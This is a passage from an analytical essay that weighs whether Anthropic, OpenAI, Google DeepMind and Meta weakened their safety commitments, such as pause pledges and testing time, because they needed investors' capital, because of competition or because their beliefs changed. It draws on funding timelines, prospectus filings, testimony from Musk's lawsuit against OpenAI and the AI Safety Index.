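A permutation test can handle the clustering more neatly. The investigator keeps the funding windows fixed and shifts the whole series of reversals forward one day at a time, preserving the spacing between them. Dates pushed past the end of the period wrap around to the beginning. The share of positions that put at least as many reversals inside funding windows as the real dates do shows how surprising the real overlap is. At least one of Anthropic's reversals falls in a window in 66% of the 1,055 positions. At least three of OpenAI's five do so in about 11%, if the disputed report about its preparedness team is dated to mid-July.

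### Choosing the window afterwards

An investigator who already knows that Anthropic changed its policy 12 days after a round might choose a window of 12 days either side. Windows that short cover only 18% of the period, so the match looks more impressive. But the investigator would probably have chosen a month if the gap had been 25 days, or a quarter if it had been 80, and windows of 90 days either side cover more than 90% of the period. For the calculation to be fair, the investigator has to choose the window before looking at the dates or count every window they would have accepted.

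The choice of cases can introduce the same bias. The tables list reversals that critics noticed, and critics may be more likely to notice a change when a large funding round is in the news. A permutation test cannot correct for this because it takes the list of reversals as given.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides a longer list of changes that was not selected for its dates. Anthropic revised the policy four times between January 2024 and February 2026, on 15 October 2024, 31 March 2025, 14 May 2025 and 24 February 2026. Two of these dates fall inside the 30-day windows, compared with about 1.8 expected by chance. The revisions as a group therefore did not cluster around funding, though money may still have influenced particular ones.

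The changelog also shows a problem with relying on timing. Anthropic published the first version of the policy, which contained the pause commitment, on 19 September 2023, and Amazon announced its first investment in the company six days later. The gap between the February 2026 round and the end of the commitment was twice as long. Anyone who concludes from timing that investors' money explains its end would also have to conclude that the money explains why Anthropic made the commitment.

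Valuations can mislead in a similar way. TechTrenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* contrasts Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion when it made the promise with its much larger size when it dropped the promise. Anthropic's valuation rose in every round, so any later change in its rules, even one that made them stricter, would coincide with a higher valuation.

The reversals coincide with model releases at least as closely as with funding rounds. OpenAI published its new framework the day before it released o3. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The Codex complaint was also about a release. These dates fit the idea that companies relax a rule when it is about to get in the way of a product. Either competition or the need for revenue could explain that. But the companies release models even more often than they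 raise money, so these matches, like those with funding rounds, could also be coincidence.

### February 2026

Anthropic closed its $30 billion round on 12 February 2026. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contained the pause commitment, took effect on 24 February.

A reversal close to a funding deal is only limited evidence of capital dependence, even on generous assumptions. Suppose capital dependence always produced reversals within 30 days of a deal, and every other cause produced them on random days, which would fall within that window with probability 0.43. The timing would then be 1 / 0.43 = 2.3 times as likely under capital dependence, raising its probability from 0.30 to 0.50. Neither assumption is realistic. A company that needs money may change a rule months before or after a round, and a rival's progress can prompt both fundraising and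 a reversal. If the timing has a probability of 0.70 under capital dependence and 0.55 under the other explanations, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the probability of capital dependence rises only to 0.35.

The order of events is also evidence against a simple concession to investors. CNBC reported on 7 January that Anthropic had signed a term sheet, an outline agreement with investors, at a valuation of $350 billion. The round closed at the same valuation, excluding the new money. Investors had therefore agreed on a price about seven weeks before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. They might have known privately that Anthropic planned to drop it, but no public evidence shows that they did.

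The next deal, a possible IPO, fits the dates better. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for an IPO, and Bloomberg described its talks with banks about a month after the policy change. A company preparing to go public might well want to remove a promise that could force it to stop work on its main product. But the dates would also fit a company that changed its policy for other reasons and was going public anyway.

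Several other things happened that month:

- Anthropic and OpenAI released rival coding models on 5 February.
- On 24 February, the day of the policy change, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a dispute over military use of its models. Duffy and Eadicicco, in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported that a $200 million contract was at risk and that it was unclear whether the meeting and the change were connected.
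- OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment on 27 February.

According to Duffy and Eadicicco, Anthropic's post about the change mentioned competitors and Washington's hostility to regulation. Both pressures had also existed for months. The announcement date cannot show which pressure mattered most. The date Anthropic's leaders made the decision would be more useful, particularly if it came before the funding round or the rival releases.

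Anthropic's accounts allow a better check, the hoop test of whether the company needed outside money at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that by 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its operations had therefore used only $9.4 billion more than they brought in, less than a third of the February round alone, so Anthropic was not about to run out of cash when it changed its policy.

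But the company had needed investors until recently and had reason to expect it would need them again. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing alone and took in $4.6 billion in revenue. By the time it published its prospectus, it had also committed to pay cloud companies around $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it could not cancel. The evidence fits a dependence on capital to pay for future growth, though this is hard to distinguish from a wish to keep up with competitors. It does not fit an urgent shortage of money.

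### SoftBank's condition

A deal's terms can be stronger evidence than its date because they show what an investor asked for. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead OpenAI's round of up to $40 billion, it told its own shareholders that it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round had reportedly obtained the right to take their money back if the company did not convert within two years.

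At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and a cap limited what investors could earn. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 introduced ordinary shares and removed the profit cap but kept the nonprofit in control. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion that December.

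This is very strong evidence that the need for capital shaped OpenAI's corporate structure. Under the condition, up to $20 billion depended on OpenAI making a specific change by a deadline, which it met.

The SoftBank deal is much weaker evidence about safety policy. OpenAI rewrote its framework 15 days after the signing, but it did not need a looser framework to issue ordinary shares. SoftBank's money depended on the uncapped shares rather than on weaker oversight, since it paid in full even though the nonprofit kept control and a nonprofit committee could still block actions on safety grounds. The deadline may even have helped safety in one respect, because OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to oppose the restructuring, and they used that leverage to secure commitments on safety oversight.

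SoftBank's condition could still affect safety policy indirectly. Shareholders with uncapped profits gain more from a fast release than capped shareholders did, and they may press for one in later years. That is a reason to watch what OpenAI does next, but it cannot explain why OpenAI changed its framework six months before the restructuring.

SoftBank's case also shows that large investors will put what they want in writing. If they cared greatly about removing a safety rule, one might expect a similar condition in some funding agreement. But outsiders know SoftBank's terms only because it is a listed company and had to tell its shareholders. Most other terms are private, including the milestones for Amazon's instalments to Anthropic. If some of those milestones are revenue targets, they could reward a faster release without mentioning safety.

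### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025, WIRED published a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to CNBC, the company had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds in 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic.

Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that without access to it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.

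The memo is unusually good evidence about motive because Amodei wrote it for employees and it was embarrassing when it leaked. He gave the need for capital as the reason for dropping a principle, and competition as the reason for needing capital. This causal chain makes the two explanations hard to separate. However, he was trying to persuade staff who might object, so he had a reason to make the decision look unavoidable.

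The principle Amodei dropped was about whose money to accept. It did not affect how Anthropic tested its models or when it would stop training them. He distinguished between the two and wanted to take the money without giving investors any control. But he recognised that investors who might put in more money later could gain "soft power", which would make their requests harder to refuse. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without concessions and refusing if investors asked for more.

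Seven months before Anthropic removed its pause commitment, then, he had described how investors could influence its policies without a written condition. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined the February 2026 round. No public evidence shows that either brought up the safety policy. The memo makes it somewhat more likely that Anthropic would give up a commitment for capital, since it had already given up one. It doesn't show whether the company would treat a safety rule as equally negotiable.

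### What the companies told stock-market investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus, and they can be liable if it misleads investors by leaving out something important. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

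Some of the risks come from Anthropic's own safety work. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company told investors that rivals without comparable safety measures might improve their models faster than it could. Anthropic also disclosed that stronger protection against model theft had delayed training of a new model by more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company also said it must divide limited funds among computing power, staff and safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which described a draft, noted that Anthropic did not say how much went to safety.

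These passages confirm that safety costs Anthropic something and that it thinks investors should know. They do not show that investors asked it to spend less on safety or promise less. Lawyers would recommend the same warnings whether the need for capital, competition or a change of mind had caused the earlier reversals, so the warnings do little to show which explanation is right.

The rules on control are more informative. The critical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that public shareholders will have no say in running the company. According to thezvi, one special share gives the seven founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust that appoints a majority of the board. New investors therefore cannot vote down a safety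 rule they dislike, but they can sell their shares or decline to buy more, which would matter most if Anthropic needed to raise money again soon.

Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against its mission. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) later reported a price of $83 a share, above the target range of $70 to $78. Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value during the autumn, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* links the cuts to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares. These figures can't show whether investors paid less because of the mission.

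The sale is evidence against the idea that investors will not fund a company that openly accepts some costs for safety. But Anthropic had removed its pause commitment eight months before it published the prospectus, so nobody knows what public investors would have paid for a company still bound by it.

If Anthropic had dropped the commitment mainly because it needed capital, it might have restored it after it became profitable and held more than $130 billion. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. That suggests competition is a better explanation than a shortage of cash. This is only modest evidence, because companies seldom restore old rules quickly and Anthropic still had to pay for its computing contracts.

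OpenAI has not published a prospectus. In its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026), the company said only that some things it wanted to do "are likely easier as a private company". These could be costly safety decisions, risky spending or something else. In September, Sam Altman postponed the listing until at least 2027, citing safety concerns, according to SmartAsset.

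OpenAI's need for money is clearer than Anthropic's. It had raised more than $185 billion by June 2026, was not close to profitability and would reportedly use up more than $100 billion by 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). Two people told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying in October to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale, according to The Paypers' summary of the report. The companies compete for investors as well as customers. OpenAI would have the same legal duty not to mislead when describing its safety commitments in a prospectus, though the document would still leave out most of what investors say in private.

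### OpenAI's mission without "safely"

In February 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, pointed out in The Conversation that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. The old mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and the new one is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim linked the change to OpenAI's restructuring and its growing need to satisfy investors.

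The change may mean less than it seems to, because the new sentence is close to the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The software developer Simon Willison compared the tax returns year by year and found that "safely" first appeared in the 2022 return. OpenAI may therefore have replaced wording used only in its tax returns with the wording it had long used in public.

The date doesn't help establish a link with money, because any of three dates could be used to suggest one. The return covered 2024, the year of the $6.6 billion round. OpenAI filed it in November 2025, weeks after the restructuring. Ebrahim's article appeared shortly before OpenAI announced its $110 billion round.

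The removal of the other phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", is better evidence of financial influence, because a company that has just given investors shares with unlimited returns can no longer easily describe itself that way. It supports what SoftBank's condition already showed about corporate form. Neither phrase specified which tests OpenAI's staff should run or when they should delay a model, so removing them did not change any safety rule.

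## Shortened and skipped safety tests at OpenAI

The date of a funding round shows only that a company was raising money when it relaxed a rule. People who worked at the company may also know what reason managers gave and whether anyone objected. OpenAI's staff and directors have described rushed or missing safety checks, first to newspapers and then under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in 2026.

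### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* recounts that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had six months of testing, while testers had only days to evaluate o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

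Eight sources make it very likely that testers had less time, but they are weaker evidence of why. Testers know their deadline and can see a rival's new model, but they may never hear what investors ask for, so they might blame rivals even if investors mattered just as much. OpenAI had signed its deal with SoftBank only 11 days earlier. Insiders also don't always know what the rules require. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

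The report also included two specific complaints. The first concerned fine-tuning tests, in which a model gets extra training in a dangerous subject, such as biology, to find out how much it could help a determined misuser. OpenAI had committed to these tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The second was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its development is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a different version.

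OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning tests. A spokesperson later told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that the reports of reduced testing were not very fair.

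Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published its new Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was glad of the update but noticed that OpenAI had abandoned its promise to test fine-tuned models. If the article was right, OpenAI had stopped keeping this promise before withdrawing it, so the reversal should be dated earlier than the new document.

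OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 the day before without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The lack of a report makes it harder to check OpenAI's testing but doesn't show that the company skipped any tests.

### How to measure testing time

"Six months" and "days" may measure different things. If staff test successive versions of a model for ten weeks and an outside group gets access five days before release, both "ten weeks" and "five days" would accurately describe how long testing took. A fair comparison has to follow the same group of testers from when they get access to when the company decides to release the model. It should also separate testing time from time spent fixing what the tests find.

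The comparison should record which version of the model the group tested. If developers changed the model afterwards, someone has to check whether the results still apply. Even a small change can matter if it removes a safeguard or gives the model a new tool.

A test's duration is also a poor measure of the effort put into it. Cutting a test from 26 weeks to one while raising the number of testers from 10 to 100 reduces the work from 260 person-weeks to 100. Automation can shorten some tests without making them worse, because computers can put thousands of questions to many copies of a model at once. It helps less with experiments where volunteers attempt a task using the model, or with open-ended searches where testers use each discovery to decide where to look next.

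| What to measure | If methods improved | If OpenAI hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Planned tests completed | All of them, or more than before | Some dropped or left unfinished |
| Old and new methods tried on one model | Both find the same dangers | The faster method misses some |
| Version tested | The final one, or a checkpoint with later changes rechecked | A checkpoint, with no recheck |
| Staff time and computing power | More computing as staff time falls | Less staff time with no extra computing |
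| Testing time across releases | Shorter for every model | Shortest when a deadline is close |

The last row is the most useful for finding the cause. Better methods should save time whether or not a rival is about to release a model. Tests should be shortest around rivals' launches if competition is the cause, and when OpenAI is trying to impress investors if capital dependence is the cause. That comparison would require access dates for many models. The Financial Times' account ends with o3, so it can't show whether OpenAI gave its 2026 models more testing time.

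Even complete records would take some judgement to interpret, because there is no agreed list of tests that a model must pass. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

The people in charge may also not learn what a long test finds. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an outside tester of GPT-4 recalls finding that OpenAI's board hadn't tried the model and didn't know about the ways around its safeguards.

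### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI had already shortened its safety tests a year before the Financial Times report. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Testers fitted the framework's evaluations into one week, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal.

Three people told the Post that some of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

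An anonymous representative of the preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. The team rehearsed the tests in advance and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

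The fallback plan was a real precaution, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders were more willing to change the model than the date. Nobody in the Post's account explained why the leaders chose that date. They may have been worried about a rival, wanted a success to show investors, or simply booked an event.

The GPT-4o case is better evidence against changed beliefs. OpenAI's representative called the one-week testing schedule "not the best way to do it" and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." He could have defended the schedule if OpenAI had concluded that a week was the right length for these tests. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but said it would allow more time in future. Eleven months later, the Financial Times' sources described another rushed test. Better automation might explain why OpenAI didn't allow the extra time it had promised, but not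 why the team regretted the GPT-4o schedule.

The dates also weaken the link with SoftBank. If the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are comparable, most of the fall in testing time came between March 2023 and May 2024, well before SoftBank agreed to invest. They may not be comparable, because GPT-4o's week of testing covered only the framework's tests for catastrophic risks.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date", but he left in February and so could not have seen the GPT-4o tests.

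### GPT-4 in India

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business. His lawyers used safety incidents to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, though the lawsuit wasn't mainly about testing. Unlike the newspapers' anonymous sources, the witnesses testified under oath and faced cross-examination.

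Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The board's job was to review models before release. Campbell didn't think this model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to set a strong precedent for more powerful ones.

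The GPT-4 test in India took place in 2022, months before the model's public release, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Semafor reported that Microsoft said in 2023 that its chat tests in India began in late 2020 with "earlier models". The first tests could have used earlier models even if later ones used GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India and later confirmed it.

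Some accounts of the trial instead mention GPT-4 Turbo, which is part of a separate dispute. It can't be the model in the India test, because OpenAI didn't announce it until 6 November 2023, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Faster, Cheaper GPT-4 Turbo* (2023).

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the India test. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against it and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising a Wall Street Journal account in *OpenAI #12*, writes that Altman allowed it. In both versions, Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors. One director, Tasha McCauley, found out informally after a board meeting.

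Microsoft was OpenAI's main funder and partner. If OpenAI objected and then let the matter drop because it needed Microsoft's money, the incident would be good evidence of capital dependence. If Altman agreed to the test because he wanted to beat Google to a new kind of search, it would support competition as the explanation. Carelessness could also explain it, since safety reviews were new and both companies may have seen the test as minor. Campbell and McCauley could describe the missing review, but neither took part in the decision, and no public testimony establishes why it was made.

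### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Murati was much more directly involved in the second incident. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She testified that this was false. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

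Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But Murati said she checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and then made sure the model went through the board, according to AI Directory. If she is right, OpenAI did carry out a review, though Altman either tried to avoid it or was mistaken about whether it was necessary.

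Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her an interest in damaging OpenAI's reputation. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive when the board fired him in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied misleading people he did business with. Murati's testimony bears on whether to trust him, but she didn't say that investors or rivals were why he wanted to skip the review.

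According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman had told directors earlier, in winter 2022, that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4 itself, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This too is evidence that directors could not rely on what they heard about safety reviews, and the motive is equally unclear.

### From research to products

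Campbell also testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there. In 2024 it dissolved her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. She left because she saw no opportunity elsewhere in the company to do the work she cared about.

Campbell was in a good position to see this change, but less so to know its causes. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and she had joined other former employees in a brief to the court in 2025. She didn't necessarily stand to gain if Musk won. Another signer, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he could lose much of his savings because he held OpenAI shares. Campbell also hurt Musk's side by conceding that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

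Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, disputed Musk's central charge, testifying that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety and that about 200 people there worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. As chair of the board's safety committee, Kolter has access to information that Campbell did not have. But he also shares responsibility for the company he was defending, and he joined the board only in August 2024, after the India test, the GPT-4 Turbo dispute and the GPT-4o launch.

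Campbell and Kolter may both be right, because a company can employ more safety staff each year while giving a growing share of its attention to products. The need for capital and competition would explain this shift about equally well, since successful products attract investors and also keep customers from going to rivals. A change in OpenAI's beliefs about the risks would explain it somewhat less well on its own, although a company might sincerely believe that it learns more about safety by releasing products.

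### Testimony that OpenAI needed vast investment

The trial left little doubt that OpenAI's leaders thought they needed outside money. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers played recorded testimony from Murati and McCauley to show that leaders thought they needed massive investment to pay for computing.

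Altman had an interest in saying so, because his defence against the claim that he had stolen a charity was that OpenAI needed capital. Old documents are better evidence, since nobody wrote them with this trial in mind. In a 2017 email about making OpenAI part of Tesla, Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and now works for one of Musk's companies, wrote that "Tesla solves the funding issue immediately". OpenAI even considered raising money with a cryptocurrency, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

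The same evidence also points to competition. OpenAI's founders wanted to surpass Google, and its lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled Musk telling staff in 2018 that he wanted to build human-level AI quickly because someone else might misuse it. Achiam thought this reckless at the time. He has more than $50 million in OpenAI shares, according to KTVU, so he too had a reason to make Musk look bad. But his account illustrates how someone can want to race without needing investors' money.

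OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether AI development required massive computing power. She agreed that commercial products required it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is also an objection to Hermle and Leicht's argument, because they assume that a developer must stay at the frontier to do useful safety work. If Campbell is right, OpenAI needed capital partly because it chose to compete at the frontier.

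Musk's lawyers offered personal enrichment as a motive, which is different from the company's need for capital. They cited a private journal in which Brockman wrote that he could gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company.

This testimony confirms that OpenAI passes the hoop test for capital dependence, but none of it shows an investor asking for a shorter safety test or an executive shortening one to satisfy an investor. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk conceded in cross-examination that operating for profit "creates some safety risk". His concession is an opinion about incentives and adds no new information about OpenAI's decisions.

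### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Musk announced he would appeal.

Musk's three claims were filed on time only if the harm occurred after August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 respectively, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that any harm to him had come earlier. The GPT-4o launch, the o3 tests and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo all came after August 2022, so jurors could reach their verdict without deciding what had happened in any of them.

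OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", while Musk called the verdict a technicality. Musk is right that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Even if he had won, the verdict would not have settled why OpenAI shortened its tests, because the court could have found that OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust without deciding whether competition, the need for capital or a changed belief led to any particular safety decision.

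### How much each item changes the odds

The figures below are rough estimates of how likely each item would be if each explanation were true. "Changed beliefs" means OpenAI sincerely concluded that it could test adequately in less time, either because of automation or because it thought the risks were lower.

| Evidence | Capital dependence | Competition | Changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sources describe short tests and blame rivals | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
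| GPT-4o's testers have a fixed date and regret the rush | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 reaches India before a safety review | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Campbell sees a shift towards products | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Leaders think they need vast investment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The Financial Times report favours competition over capital dependence by 1.4 to 1, and the GPT-4o launch does so by 1.2 to 1. The launch is twice as likely under competition as under changed beliefs. The testimony about investment favours capital dependence over competition by only about 1.1 to 1, because a company in an expensive race would need money whichever pressure led it to shorten a test. The India test leaves the odds unchanged.

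With the earlier starting probabilities, the combined evidence raises the probability of competition from 0.40 to 0.60, lowers that of changed beliefs from 0.30 to 0.10, and leaves that of capital dependence at 0.30.

Multiplying the figures treats the items as independent, which probably exaggerates the result. The Post and the Financial Times may have spoken to some of the same people, and staff who regretted one rushed launch would be more likely to complain about the next. Without the GPT-4o row, competition rises only to 0.52 and changed beliefs fall only to 0.17. A record of the meeting where OpenAI's leaders chose GPT-4o's launch date could change the odds more than anything in the table, especially if it showed whether they were discussing a rival's plans or an upcoming funding round.

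## Whether companies with their own cash behave differently

Google and Meta are the obvious comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic because they face the same competition but don't need new investors. If companies weaken commitments because they need capital, Google and Meta should reverse fewer of theirs, or reverse them later, while if competition is the cause, their cash should make little difference.

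With only four companies, even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence. Suppose exactly two of the four had dropped a commitment, and they were the two that needed investors. There are six ways to choose two companies from four, so chance alone would produce this result one time in six.

### The AI Safety Index

The widest comparison of the companies' promises is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark chairs. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Five of the companies answered the survey, including all four compared here.

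Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. The experts graded the companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. It kept individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

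| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Plans for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which needed investors, received better grades than Google DeepMind and Meta, which did not. This is only a weak objection to the idea that companies weaken commitments because they need capital, since the grades measure how good a company's practices are and the explanation concerns why those practices changed. Practices can worsen from a high starting point or improve from a low one. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition that criticised it for weakening its pause commitment.

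The panel may also be inclined to grade harshly. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. A harsh panel would lower every company's grade but might not change their ranking. It could also interpret an ambiguous revision as a weaker commitment, so the companies' wording is better evidence than the grades.

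### Four pause commitments

The most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. The passages the Future of Life Institute quotes from their frameworks support this more strongly for some companies than for others.

Google DeepMind's retreat is the easiest to follow. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company said that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it said only that its response "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no commitment to pause, though version 3.1 still requires an internal body to judge the remaining risk acceptable before any external release.

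Under Meta's old framework, the company had to "Stop" development at the "Critical" risk level, and the instruction at the lower "High" level was "Do not release". In April 2026 Meta replaced these fixed instructions with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". In the same revision, Meta also added loss of control over AI to the risks it tests for and promised a public report with each major release.

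The case against OpenAI is less clear. The institute contrasts a 2023 rule, "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", with an April 2025 rule that OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the first rule covers release and the second covers development, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI weakened either commitment. The competitor clause that OpenAI added to the April 2025 document is a clearer weakening.

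Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on whether it has a significant lead over its rivals.

In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell says that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which goes further than these documents do. Meta's framework still requires mitigations, and Google DeepMind's still requires someone to accept the remaining risk. Both companies removed a fixed stopping point and will instead decide at the time whether to stop.

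The dates allow a rough test of whether the companies with their own cash held out longer.

| Company | Main source of money | Commitment published | First weakened | Months kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Parent company's profits | May 2024 | Feb 2025 | 9 |
| Meta | Own profits | Feb 2025 | Apr 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI | Investors | Dec 2023 | Apr 2025 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Investors | Sep 2023 | Feb 2026 | 29 |

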